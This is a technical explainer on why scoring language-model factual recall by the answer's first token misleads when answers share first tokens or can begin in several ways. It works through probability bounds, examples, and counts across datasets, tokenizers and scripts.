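# Shared first tokens among competing answers in factual recall evaluation

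## Why factual recall is scored by the first token of the answer

In factual recall, a language model produces a fact it learned in training, without consulting a document. For example, a model that has learned where the Space Needle is will complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Researchers study these completions to measure how much a model knows, and to trace where the model stores that knowledge and how it reaches the output.

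Many of these studies look only at the answer's first token, the first piece of text the model would produce, and use it to represent the whole answer. This shortcut works when each possible answer has only one first token and shares it with no other answer. It can fail because two answers start with the same token, as John Adams and John Tyler do, or because one answer can start with different tokens, as when a model calls the same country the United States, America or the USA.

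### Facts, tokens and logits

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt, and the model has to supply the object, which is the answer.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called its vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models used throughout this literature, each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer name is split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

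Spaces also affect how an answer is split into tokens. Many tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) attach the space before a word to the word itself, so "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are different entries in the vocabulary. Tokenizers can treat numbers differently. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) reports that the tokenizer of its main model, OLMo-3-7B, turns a space followed by "1743" into three tokens: the space, "174" and "3". The same answer can therefore be one token for one model and several for another, and its first token can be a whole name, a syllable or only a space.

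Most answers in ordinary question sets are longer than one token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that only about a tenth of the questions in three English benchmarks had single-token answers. The first tokens of answers in those benchmarks averaged a few characters. In the non-Latin scripts they tested, most first tokens were a single character.

When a model processes a prompt, it computes a number called a logit at the last position for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which is how likely the model is to continue with "Seattle", "Portland", "the", and so on. The simplest way to generate text is greedy decoding, which appends the most probable token to the prompt, runs the model again, and repeats until the answer is complete.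 Each new token needs another step, and each step depends on the tokens already chosen.

### What first-token scoring is and why researchers use it

In first-token scoring, a researcher judges a model's answer only by the probability, rank or logit of the answer's first token. If the right answer is "Pietro Mennea", the researcher looks up "Piet" in the next-token distribution and ignores any later tokens.

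Researchers score the first token partly because it takes little computation. The score requires only one forward pass, a single run of the model over the prompt. This matters little for a quiz of a thousand questions, but a lot for experiments on the model's internals. In causal tracing, a researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, restores one internal state at a time, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt has 480 states to restore, one for each layer at each token. With ten samples of random noise for each state, one fact takes 4,800 runs. Generating a full answer every time would multiply that number by the answer's length in tokens.

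Researchers can also score the whole answer by appending it to the prompt and reading the probabilities of all its tokens in one pass, which takes less compute than generating it. But those probabilities come from several positions, and at the later ones the model has already seen the start of the answer. A researcher who wants to know how information about the Space Needle turns into "Seattle" prefers one position at which the model has seen only the question. First-token scoring provides that position, both for reading internal states and for intervening on them. It also leaves no text to grade, so nobody has to decide whether "Seattle, Washington" or "the Emerald City" counts as correct.

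Scoring by the first token also has some scientific support. Sok and colleagues measured entropy, the spread of probability over possible tokens, at each position in Llama-3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. Entropy was highest at the first token and dropped sharply afterwards. First-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer did. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which studies how predictions form from layer to layer, reports that in correctly recalled answers of several tokens, the first token needs more layers of processing than the later ones. These results suggest that much of the processing involved in recall happens at the start, but neither establishes that the first token identifies the answer. After a model produces "John", for example, several presidents with that first name may still be possible answers.

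### Two ways for the token and the answer to come apart

A shared first token occurs when two or more different answers begin with the same token. Suppose a model is asked to name the second president of the United States. The right answer is John Adams, and the score is the probability the model gives to "John". A model that would answer "John Tyler" also gives "John" a high probability, so it receives full credit for a wrong answer.

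A split answer is one that can begin with different tokens. Suppose the prompt asks which country has Washington as its capital, and the dataset lists "United States". A model that continues with "America" or "USA" is correct, but the metric counts a miss because it checks only for "United". Answers can be split by aliases (other accepted names for the same thing) or by differences in spelling, capitalization or a leading space. Split answers make a model look less informed than it is, whereas shared first tokens tend to make it look more informed.

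### How the convention arose

The practice goes back to LAMA, a benchmark that scored single tokens for a different reason. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, which turned facts into sentences with a gap and ranked every word in a common vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens by the probability a model gave it. The main score was the share of facts for which the right word ranked first. The best model, BERT-large, reached 32.3% on the largest set of facts. LAMA admitted only one-token answers because, Petroni and colleagues argued, decoding longer ones would bring in settings such as beam size and length normalization, which would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. They dropped two of the five relations in one source because most of the answers were too long, and called multi-token answers an open challenge.

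The paper does not discuss shared first tokens and did not need to, because if every answer is a single token, two different answers are always different tokens. But one answer's probability can still be split between spellings, as the paper's own sample of BERT-large's output shows. For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, the model gave "Labour" the highest probability, about 27%, and the listed answer "Labor" about 6%. For the position Clement VII held, it gave "cardinal" 9%, "Pope" 8% and "pope" 7%. Only "pope" counted as correct, so the item was scored as a miss, although the two spellings together had a higher probability than "cardinal".

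*Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) was an early criticism of the single-token rule. It argued that even everyday concepts take several tokens in many languages, giving the Chinese word for "library" as an example, and that a blank can have many correct answers, which LAMA's ranking tends to ignore.

Later work on the internals of GPT-style models still measured a single token, although answers could now be longer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find the layers that matter most when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They had the model generate text greedily and kept 1,000 facts for which it named the right object before any other capitalized word. They then measured the probability of what they call the "correct object token", which averaged 27.0% on intact prompts and 8.47% after they corrupted the subject. Neither the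 account of the tracing experiments nor the description of CounterFact, the paper's dataset of 21,919 altered facts, mentions that two objects could share a first token.

Geva and colleagues, who took their prompts from CounterFact, were more explicit. They said they would call the predicted token "the attribute" even when it was only the beginning of a name, such as "Wash" for "Washington". For each of two models, they kept about 1,200 queries that the model answered correctly. Their measures all depend on the predicted token. They blocked the flow of information between positions and recorded how far that token's probability fell. They also counted an "extraction event" whenever the token that an attention layer promoted most strongly was the model's final prediction, which happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries. The paper does not discuss which other answers could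 begin with the same fragment, even in its limitations section.

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a linear map could reproduce the step from a subject to its object across 47 relations, judging success by the object's first token alone. They warned in an appendix that if several objects share a first token, the method may label a wrong prediction as correct. Their example is the relation between people and their universities, where many names start with "University of". They counted the distinct first tokens in each relation and found that many relations had few or no collisions, but conceded that the criterion limits which relations the method can test reliably. For LLaMA-13B they left out two relations about presidents and years, since its tokenizer splits years into digits and most of the answers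 start with "1". They said less about the opposite problem, where a correct prediction is marked wrong. They noted that a subject may have more than one correct object, as a fruit may have several colours, but did not discuss objects with several names.

The convention is still in use. *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a study of how models silently settle on one of two answers, tracks the difference in log probability between the two answers' first tokens across layers. If both answers began with the same token, that difference would be zero in every layer, whichever answer the model was about to give. Some researchers have moved away from exact matching. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares generated tokens with candidate answers by similarity of meaning, on the grounds that larger models often give the right answer in words that aren't on the list.

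Rohweder and colleagues use first-token scoring but also criticize it. They argue that a correct "University" is not a reliable sign that the model knows where someone studied, and that future evaluations should score complete answers. In their experiments, the model wrote "Sao" for São Paulo and this counted as a miss, and the single letter "N" could count as a hit for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau.

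### What researchers use the score to decide

One number now serves three purposes, and the two failures do different damage to each.

The oldest use of first-token scoring is to decide whether a model knows a fact. Petroni and colleagues defined knowledge as success in predicting the missing object. If the object is one token long, that token is the whole answer. If it is a longer name that starts with "John", a high score for "John" is evidence that the model will name some John. How strongly this suggests that the model knows the right one depends on how many other Johns it might plausibly name.

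Causal tracing and extraction events are instead used to find which part of the model supplied the fact. Even if the model has the right answer, it can be unclear what a given component contributed. A layer that promotes "John" may have singled out Adams, or it may have promoted a first name shared by several presidents. A layer that promotes "America" gets no credit if the researcher measures only "United".

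The last use of first-token scoring is to decide whether an intervention changed the answer. The researcher edits an internal state, or copies one in from a run on another prompt (patching), and checks whether the new answer's first token now scores higher than the old one's. If the answer changes from John Adams to John Tyler, this check can't detect it, because both names start with the same token. If the model gives the new answer under an alias with a different first token, the old answer's score falls without a matching rise in the score for the new answer.

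Errors in judging what a model knows also carry over into the other two, because most studies of mechanism begin by discarding the facts that the model gets wrong. Hernandez and colleagues kept 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples for GPT-J, judging correctness by the first token. This filter keeps a wrong answer as a recalled fact if it starts with the right token, and it discards a right answer given under another name along with the facts the model never learned.

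## What a first-token probability can say about an answer

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) give a formula for how far shared first tokens and split answers can distort a first-token score. They needed to estimate, from the next-token distribution alone, whether a model that gives a wrong answer had still put substantial probability on the right one.

### The next token as a mixture of answers

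In their account, a model about to answer a question has a set of candidate answers. Each candidate has a probability, which Yeom and colleagues call the model's belief in it, and each has its own probabilities for how it begins. The probability of a first token v is then a weighted average over the candidates c:

P(v) = sum over all c of P(v | c) × P(c)

Here P(c) is the belief in answer c, and P(v | c) is the chance that the model starts with v when it gives answer c. If the belief in John Adams is 0.35 and the model always starts that answer with "John", Adams contributes 0.35 to the probability of "John". Other answers that start with "John" contribute the rest. Statisticians call this kind of weighted average a mixture.

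A researcher can read P(v) from the model's output but has to estimate the beliefs. Yeom and colleagues estimate the belief in an answer from its first-token set, which holds every token that can begin an accepted form of the answer. For the United States, the set might hold "United", "America" and "USA". They add up the probabilities of these tokens to get the pooled first-token probability, M (P_mass in their notation). Ordinary first-token scoring is the same calculation with only one token in the set.

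Completeness and leakage determine how close M comes to the belief. Completeness, γ, is the chance that a model giving this answer starts it with a token in the set. Leakage is the chance that a model giving a different answer starts with a token in the set. Leakage varies between competing answers, and Yeom and colleagues use ε for the largest value.

### How far the score can be from the belief

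To get M, add up the mixture formula over the tokens in the set. The answer itself contributes γP(c), and each rival contributes its leakage times the belief in it:

M = γP(c) + sum over rivals r of (leakage of r) × P(r)

The beliefs in all the rivals add up to 1 − P(c), and no rival leaks more than ε. Their combined contribution is therefore at least 0 and at most ε(1 − P(c)), which gives

γP(c) ≤ M ≤ γP(c) + ε(1 − P(c))

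Now subtract P(c) from all three parts. The left side becomes −(1 − γ)P(c). The right side becomes ε(1 − P(c)) minus the same (1 − γ)P(c), and leaving out that subtraction can only make the limit more generous. The result is

−(1 − γ)P(c) ≤ M − P(c) ≤ ε(1 − P(c))

M can fall below the belief by at most the left-hand limit, which depends only on split answers that the set fails to cover, and exceed it by at most the right-hand limit, which depends only on shared first tokens.

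Yeom and colleagues print a looser bound, which allows a gap of up to (1 − γ) + (K − 1)ε, where K is the number of candidate answers. The factor K − 1 counts ε once for every rival, as if each had a belief of 1. But the rivals' beliefs total at most 1, and ε is the largest leakage from any of them, so the factor is unnecessary. The intermediate lines of their proof contain the tighter limits. The difference is large for questions with many possible answers. With 20 candidates, γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.05, the printed bound allows a gap of 1.05, which rules nothing out, since both numbers lie between 0 and 1. If the belief is 0.40, the tighter limits put M between 0.36 and 0.43.

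A researcher knows M and wants to find the belief, so the inequality has to be solved for the belief. If the set is complete (γ = 1), the belief is between (M − ε)/(1 − ε) and M. When the pooled probability M is 0.60, the belief is between 0.58 and 0.60 if ε is 0.05, and between 0.20 and 0.60 if ε is 0.5.

If some rival always begins with a token in the set, ε is 1. The upper limit on M is then 1, which was already certain, and the belief could be anything from 0 to 0.60. A high M is therefore no longer evidence for the answer, though a low M is still evidence against it, because the belief can't be higher than M when the set is complete.

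The score can still be accurate when ε is 1, because ε doesn't depend on how likely a rival with the same first token is. If the belief in John Tyler is only 0.01 and there are no other Johns, the probability of "John" overstates the belief in John Adams by just 0.01. The bound has to allow for the worst case. To find the actual error, a researcher needs to know how much belief goes to each such rival, and the first-token probability doesn't provide that.

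### Two Johns and a Thomas

Suppose a model is asked a question about an American president. It gives a probability of 0.35 to John Adams, 0.25 to John Tyler and 0.40 to Thomas Jefferson, and it always begins its answer with the first name. "John" then has a probability of 0.60 and "Thomas" 0.40. A common scoring rule counts the model as correct if the listed answer's first token has the highest probability.

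| Listed answer | Belief | First token | Its probability | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Adams | 0.35 | John | 0.60 | correct |
| John Tyler | 0.25 | John | 0.60 | correct |
| Thomas Jefferson | 0.40 | Thomas | 0.40 | wrong |

First-token scoring gives the model credit if the dataset lists Tyler, its least probable answer, but not if the dataset lists Jefferson, its most probable answer.

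A shared first token also changes what the model writes. Greedy decoding picks "John" first, because 0.60 is more than 0.40. Given "John", the probability of "Adams" is 0.35/0.60, or about 58%, and that of "Tyler" is about 42%. The output is John Adams, although the model gives Jefferson a higher probability than either John Adams or John Tyler. Rejecting Jefferson therefore predicts the greedy output correctly but describes the model's beliefs poorly. Crediting Tyler is wrong because Tyler is neither the greedy output nor the model's most probable answer.

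If the model instead samples each token according to its probability, it answers Jefferson 40% of the time, more often than any other name. A search for the most probable complete answer would also find Jefferson. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) notes that choosing the most probable token at each step can produce a wrong answer even when a correct one is more probable as a whole. The paper therefore measures a model's knowledge by how the model scores many candidate answers rather than by the one it produces.

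It is unclear how many real errors arise this way. Sok and colleagues searched over possible first characters without using the right answer, but this improved results little because the models ranked their own wrong starts higher. This suggests that trying other beginnings is not enough to fix most recall errors.

### One country under three names

An answer's probability can be split among the first tokens of its different names. Suppose the listed answer is "United States" and the next-token distribution gives "United" 0.25, "America" 0.15, "USA" 0.12 and "China" 0.30. First-token scoring counts this as a miss because "China" ranks first instead of "United".

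The three American tokens have a pooled probability of 0.52. If they lead only to the United States, and no other token leads there, the belief in the United States is also 0.52. A set containing only "United" then has a completeness of 0.25/0.52, or about 0.48. Its score of 0.25 is 0.27 below the belief, the largest shortfall the lower limit allows.

Greedy decoding would still output "China", since no single American token beats it. As with Jefferson, the score predicts the output correctly but is misleading about which answer has more total probability. This counts as an error when measuring what a user would see, but the pooled figure is more informative for studying what the model has learned.

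Pooling can cause the opposite problem, because "United" also begins United Kingdom and United Arab Emirates. If 0.10 of the 0.25 probability on "United" belongs to United Kingdom, the pooled probability of 0.52 overstates a belief of 0.42. Adding a token to the set can raise both completeness and leakage. Yeom and colleagues faced this trade-off when they built their sets. For each alias, they included the original, lowercase and capitalized forms, with and without a leading space. They left out all-capital forms, because these often begin with a single-letter token that would appear in the sets of many unrelated answers. Their sets typically had 12 to 20 tokens.

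Researchers rarely have a full list of aliases, but they can sometimes show that the missing ones don't matter. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) compare the total probability outside the listed answers with the gap between the top two. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", it would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In the country example, "United" and "China" are only 0.05 apart and leave 0.45 unassigned, so counting other names could change the order, and in this case it does.

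Wiegreffe and colleagues designed this test for complete answers to multiple-choice questions, and it worked well when the prompt included the choices. They also gave six models of the time only the question, as a study of factual recall would. The test then ruled out an effect of synonyms for fewer than a fifth of the questions in every setting, and usually far fewer, because too much probability fell on text outside the listed answers.

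### Scoring the whole answer

A shared first token stops being a problem if the researcher scores the whole answer. The full-answer probability is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token | first) × … × P(last token | all earlier ones)

For John Adams the product is 0.60 × 0.58, or 0.35, and for John Tyler it is 0.60 × 0.42, or 0.25. These products separate the model's confidence in the two answers, which the first-token probability had combined. Since no factor is greater than 1, the product can't exceed the probability of the first token, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out. A low first-token probability can therefore rule out a particular wording, but a high one can't confirm it.

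When two answers begin the same way, the first token at which they differ is their branching token. For Adams and Tyler this is the second token. For "University of Oxford" and "University of Cambridge" it is the third, if each word is one token. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested two models in a survey format with seven stances. Both models' tokenizers gave "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" the same first token, so the paper multiplied the probability of "Strongly" by the probability of "Agree" or "Disagree" at the next position.

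A researcher comparing two answers that begin with the same tokens can skip those tokens, because they multiply both probabilities by the same amount. The odds of Adams against Tyler are 0.35 to 0.25, or 7 to 5, and the odds of "Adams" against "Tyler" after "John" are the same. If the answers continue past the token where they branch, the comparison must also include the probabilities of the remaining tokens. A score taken after "John" can't be used to compare Adams with Jefferson, because those answers differ from the first token. When there are several rivals, the right answer may not branch from all of them at the same position.

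Full-answer probability alone doesn't solve the problem of split answers, because "United States" and "America" are still different strings. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add up the full probabilities of all the listed wordings of an answer, then divide by the total for all the candidate answers. If the figures in the country example were full-answer probabilities, this would give the United States 63% and China 37%, leaving out the 18% of probability that went elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues warn that the result is a preference among specified answers in specified wordings, not the model's unrestricted belief.

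The method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples answers from the model, groups those that mean the same thing, and adds up the probabilities within each group. It doesn't need a list of wordings in advance, so it can pick up aliases that no dataset includes, but it misses wordings that the model rarely produces.

Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because their probabilities are products of more factors. Some researchers correct for this by averaging the log probabilities over the tokens. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, used such an average in the first version of their software but later dropped it as their measure of confidence. They dropped it because a per-token average is not the probability of any event, so a researcher can't add these averages across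 aliases or compare them with a belief.

### When one answer is the beginning of another

The product still overstates the probability of an answer that is the beginning of another, as "George Washington" is of "George Washington Carver", the agricultural scientist. Suppose the tokens of "George Washington" have a combined probability of 0.50, and after them the model continues with "Carver" 60% of the time and ends the name 40% of the time. The product for "George Washington Carver" is 0.30, which is lower than the 0.50 for "George Washington". But the 0.50 includes every case in which the model goes on to write "Carver". The probability that the model names the president is only 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.20, so the scientist is the more likely answer.

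When one answer is the beginning of another, the shorter answer's product of token probabilities is never lower than the longer one's, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1. The two answers also have no branching token in the ordinary sense, since the shorter one ends before they differ. The correction is to multiply by a stop probability, the chance that the answer ends where the researcher's version of it ends.

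*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model's probability for a string as the product of the string's token probabilities and the probability of a special end-of-sequence symbol. Without that last factor, the product is a prefix probability, the chance that a text begins with that string, whatever comes after.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found that many linguistic studies had made a similar mistake with single words. The tokenizers of GPT-style models mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the tokens of a short word can also be the start of a longer one. Their correction accounts for the probability that the next token begins a new word. Applying it to two earlier analyses changed the measured quantities by statistically significant amounts but didn't change the conclusions. The correction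 isn't enough for names. If "Carver" follows "Washington", it begins a new word, so the correction would confirm that the word "Washington" is finished but not that the name is.

Marques and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the answer format. Their software tests small models on single-digit sums, with every number from 2 to 36 as a candidate answer. Because "2" can be the beginning of "20", they end each candidate with a line break and include the line break's probability in the product, which makes the two answers mutually exclusive. This is easy when the answer is a number on its own line. In ordinary prose, a model may write "George Washington was the first president", where the text continues after the name. The researcher would then have to add up the probabilities of all the continuations that don't extend the name, or use a prompt that gets the model to write only the answer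 and stop.

In multiple-choice tests, one choice is rarely the beginning of another. Wiegreffe and colleagues found this in at most 24 of 1,140 questions from the MMLU benchmark, 5 of 500 from CommonsenseQA, and none of 500 from OpenbookQA. They checked because the probabilities of a question's choices can add up to more than 1 when one choice begins another. In open-ended recall, no list of choices limits how a model can extend an answer. Yeom and colleagues mention models that wrote "New York Times" for New York and "Saint Petersburg Beach" for Saint Petersburg.

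If the longer string is an alias of the same answer, the calculation doesn't need a stop probability. "United States" and "United States of America" are both correct, and the prefix probability of the first already includes that of the second. Adding the two would count the longer string's probability twice. Pimentel and Meister's rule is to drop the longer string from such sets.

### What the mixture model assumes

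The bound doesn't require the model to consider candidate answers before it produces a token, although Yeom and colleagues describe it as implicitly doing so. A researcher can define the model's belief in an answer as the share of responses that would give that answer if the model sampled repeatedly from its own probabilities. Each sampled response has a first token and a final answer, so the mixture formula follows from ordinary probability, whether or not the model had settled on an answer before it began.

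Claims about the model's internal process do depend on the assumption. In the presidents example, the model may have represented Adams and Tyler as separate options from the start, or it may have settled only on "John" and worked out the surname afterwards. Both processes give the same probabilities. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this argument about a guessing game in which a model picks a number between 1 and 10. A later answer of "7" doesn't show that the model had chosen 7 beforehand. The question adds tokens, which changes the model's internal state, and a difference between runs may arise only when the next token is drawn at random.

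Experiments suggest that models settle on later tokens early in some tasks and not in others. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's processing of a prompt reveals about later parts of the output. The connection faded quickly in sentences generated from artificial grammars but held steady or grew in a path-finding task. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B work through simple arithmetic questions before giving a verdict. Its preference between the two possible verdicts became stable an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. Neither study tested the recall of names. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is more relevant because its method for reading internal states could tell apart concepts that begin with the same token. Those states can therefore carry more than the first token of a name, but this doesn't establish that a model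 answering a question has already chosen among the candidates.

Belief in this sense is also narrower than knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models, and trained a classifier to recognize correct answers from the models' internal states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probability of giving such an answer is close to zero, so any score based on output probabilities, including the full-answer probability, will count the fact as unknown.

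The candidates in the mixture must also cover everything else the model might do, including refusing to answer or opening with a phrase like "The answer is". When Yeom and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B without instruction tuning (the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests), it put 96–99% of its first-token probability on filler. Completeness is then close to zero for every answer, so a low pooled probability is not evidence against any of them. The bound still holds, but a researcher who assumes γ is 1 will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

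Researchers cannot read γ or ε from the next-token distribution. To estimate them, they have to sample many complete answers from the model, sort them by meaning, and count their first tokens, which is most of the work that first-token scoring was supposed to avoid.

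## How often answers share a first token or start in several ways

Running a dataset's answers through a tokenizer and counting how many begin with the same token takes much less compute than sampling answers from a model. The count shows where a first-token score could go wrong, but not which answers a model is likely to confuse.

### Sharing within one relation

Rohweder and colleagues computed a collapse rate for each of the 47 relations in the LRE dataset, which Hernandez and colleagues had collected. The collapse rate is the fraction of a relation's distinct answers that share a first token with another of its answers. If the answers were John Adams, John Tyler, Thomas Jefferson and James Madison, the collapse rate would be 50%, because two of the four begin with "John".

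Six relations have a collapse rate above 25%. The highest rates are for a person's mother (61%), father (58%) and university (45%). The other 41 are at 25% or below, which fits the earlier finding that many relations have few or no collisions. But counting by relation makes the problem look smaller than it is, because mother and father are the two largest relations in the dataset. Together they have 1,985 of the 9,696 factual examples, about a fifth.

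The collapse rate counts answers that share a first token with at least one other answer, but not how many others they share it with. The rate for the 69 universities is 45%, which means 31 of them share a first token. Of these, 29 begin with "University", so the other two must share a different token with each other. If the 31 instead formed 14 pairs and one group of three, the rate would still be 45%, but knowing the first token would narrow the answer to two or three universities rather than 29.

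The chance that two answers picked at random share a first token separates these cases. If n answers include n(v) that begin with token v, the chance is

sum over all v of n(v) × (n(v) − 1), divided by n × (n − 1)

For the actual universities, this is (29 × 28 + 2 × 1)/(69 × 68), or about 17%. For the 14 pairs and a group of three, it is 0.7%.

The collapse rate also counts each answer once, even if it is the correct answer to several questions. The university relation has 91 people for its 69 universities. First-token scoring would credit a model that always answered "University" for at least 29 of those people. OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of the 91.

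### Sharing across a question set

Sok and colleagues counted sharing in three English question sets, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions. They wanted to know whether giving a model the first token of the right answer helps more when that token identifies the answer. For each question, they counted the distinct answers in the same dataset that begin with the right answer's first token. Adding up the groups they report gives these totals:

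| Answers in the dataset with this first token | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unique) | 1,628 | 24% |
| 2–5 | 2,770 | 41% |
| 6–20 | 1,489 | 22% |
| 21 or more | 901 | 13% |

For about three quarters of the 6,788 questions, the answer's first token also begins at least one other answer. For roughly one question in eight, at least 20 other answers begin with the same token.

The table covers only half of the 13,635 questions. Sok and colleagues left out first tokens shorter than three characters and answers that consist of a single token. With the Llama-3 tokenizer they used for this count, about 42% of first tokens have one or two characters, and about 10% are the whole answer. A one-letter token can begin many names, so including the short tokens would probably lower the share of unique first tokens. Including the single-token answers might raise it, since another answer would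 have to begin with the same complete word to share its first token with one of them.

A more serious limitation is that the count pools answers to unrelated questions. It overstates the competition when, for example, a singer's name and a river's name share a first token, because a model asked for a singer is unlikely to answer with a river. It can also understate the competition, because a plausible wrong answer counts only if it is the right answer to another question in the dataset. If no question has John Tyler as its answer, he adds nothing to the count for "John". Sok and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy for the number of plausible answers a token allows.

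They also sorted the questions by expected answer type, but did not break down the sharing counts by type. People were the largest group, with 4,107 questions, so first names may account for much of the sharing. The collapse rates come closer to measuring real competition because all the answers in a relation are of the same kind. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because one counts questions and the other counts distinct answers.

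### Larger pools and common openings

Shared first tokens become more common as the number of possible answers grows. The relation between landmarks and continents has 947 examples but only five distinct answers, so there are few chances for two answers to share a first token. The mother relation has close to a thousand distinct answers, because nearly every person has a different one.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each answer starts with one of 1,000 equally common tokens, chosen independently. The chance that a given answer shares its first token with at least one of the other n − 1 answers is

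1 − (1 − 1/1000)^(n − 1)

The chance is 2% with 24 answers, about the number of capitals in the LRE dataset, and 63% with 1,000. Enlarging a dataset will therefore usually increase sharing, even if the tokenizer and the kind of answer stay the same. Dataset size also affects the counts for the question sets. The same answer will tend to look more ambiguous in TriviaQA, which has 7,075 questions with answers of at least two tokens, than in WebQuestions, which has 1,866.

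Pool size can't explain the 45% observed for universities, though, because the formula gives less than 7% for 69 answers. The difference comes from naming customs, which make some openings much more common than others. University names often start with the type of institution and give the distinguishing place name later. In many countries, given names, which many people share, come before surnames. Yeom and colleagues also mention "Sir" and "Saint" as openings that many names share.

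### The same names under different tokenizers

Whether two names share a first token also depends on where the tokenizer cuts them. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of a tokenizer that keeps "Emily" whole but splits "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". The two names share their first four letters but start with different tokens. "Emilee" would share its first token with any other name that the tokenizer starts with "Emi".

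Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names, taken from Florida's voter register and American baby-name records, through 12 tokenizers. DeepSeek's tokenizer kept 4,998 names as single tokens. Aya's kept the most, 20,020, but still split about 96% of the names, although most of those it split are rare. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12 tokenizers. Common names were much more likely to be single tokens, and long names were less likely.

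This creates two kinds of collision between people. If a first name is a single token, two answers collide when the people share that name, as John Adams and John Tyler do. If the tokenizer splits the name, people with different first names can collide too. The second kind probably doesn't affect all groups equally. Among 7,469 fairly common names, at least one tokenizer kept 49.8% of the names associated with men whole, but only 25.7% of those associated with women. A difference remained after Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for how common and how long the names were. They did not count collisions, so the effect on collapse rates is unknown.

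Tokenizers also differ in the length of the first token. For the three English question sets, Sok and colleagues found that an answer's first token averaged 3.84 characters with Gemma-3's tokenizer, 3.16 with Llama-3's and 3.06 with Qwen-2.5's. The first token was a single character in 20%, 26% and 31% of answers, respectively. A researcher who repeats a study on a different model may therefore find that the same answers share first tokens more or less often.

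### Years and other numbers

Rohweder and colleagues tested how often a linear approximation of OLMo-3-7B picked the same first token as the model. For presidents' birth years and election years, the two agreed every time. This agreement was uninformative because the first token of every year was the bare space before it, and both had produced only that space.

To correct this, they moved the space to the end of the prompt, so that the next token had to contain digits. Agreement fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. If their collapse rates had counted the bare space as a first token, both relations would have scored 100%. The mother relation leads the ranking at 61%, so the published rates presumably exclude the space.

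Even after the correction, the first token of 1743 is "174", which identifies only the decade. If the tokenizer splits other years the same way, Andrew Johnson's birth year (1808) and Abraham Lincoln's (1809) both begin with "180". LLaMA-13B splits numbers into single digits, so the first token is only "1". All the years in the same list, or only some of them, can therefore share a first token, depending on the tokenizer and on whether the prompt ends with a space.

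### Scripts other than the Latin alphabet

Results differ more between languages than between tokenizers on English text. Sok and colleagues also examined MKQA, a set of questions with answers in many languages. The table shows, for seven of those languages, the percentage of answers that begin with a single-character token.

| Language | Gemma-3 | Llama-3 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.3 | 19.5 | 46.8 |
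| Spanish | 39.5 | 21.9 | 49.3 |
| Russian | 64.9 | 56.3 | 87.7 |
| Arabic | 58.5 | 38.1 | 54.3 |
| Japanese | 60.3 | 49.7 | 71.3 |
| Chinese | 84.1 | 64.1 | 77.5 |
| Korean | 91.0 | 65.2 | 93.5 |

The English row differs from the figures for the other three English question sets, where Gemma-3's rate was only 20%. Numbers are a likely reason. MKQA includes dates written like "1776-07-04". The Gemma-3 and Qwen-2.5 tokenizers split numbers into single digits, while Llama-3's keeps up to three digits together.

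How often answers collapse also depends on how much a single character narrows down the answer, so these percentages are not collapse rates. Russian has 33 letters, so thousands of answers that begin with a one-letter token must fall into a few dozen large groups. Chinese has thousands of characters, and one of them may be a whole word or a distinctive part of a name. Sok and colleagues also say that a single Chinese or Korean character specifies much more of the answer than a Cyrillic letter does. By this reasoning, shared first tokens should be a bigger problem in Russian than in Chinese, even though Chinese has the higher percentage under two of the three tokenizers. To confirm this, a researcher would have to count the answers that begin with each token in each language.

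### How many ways one answer can start

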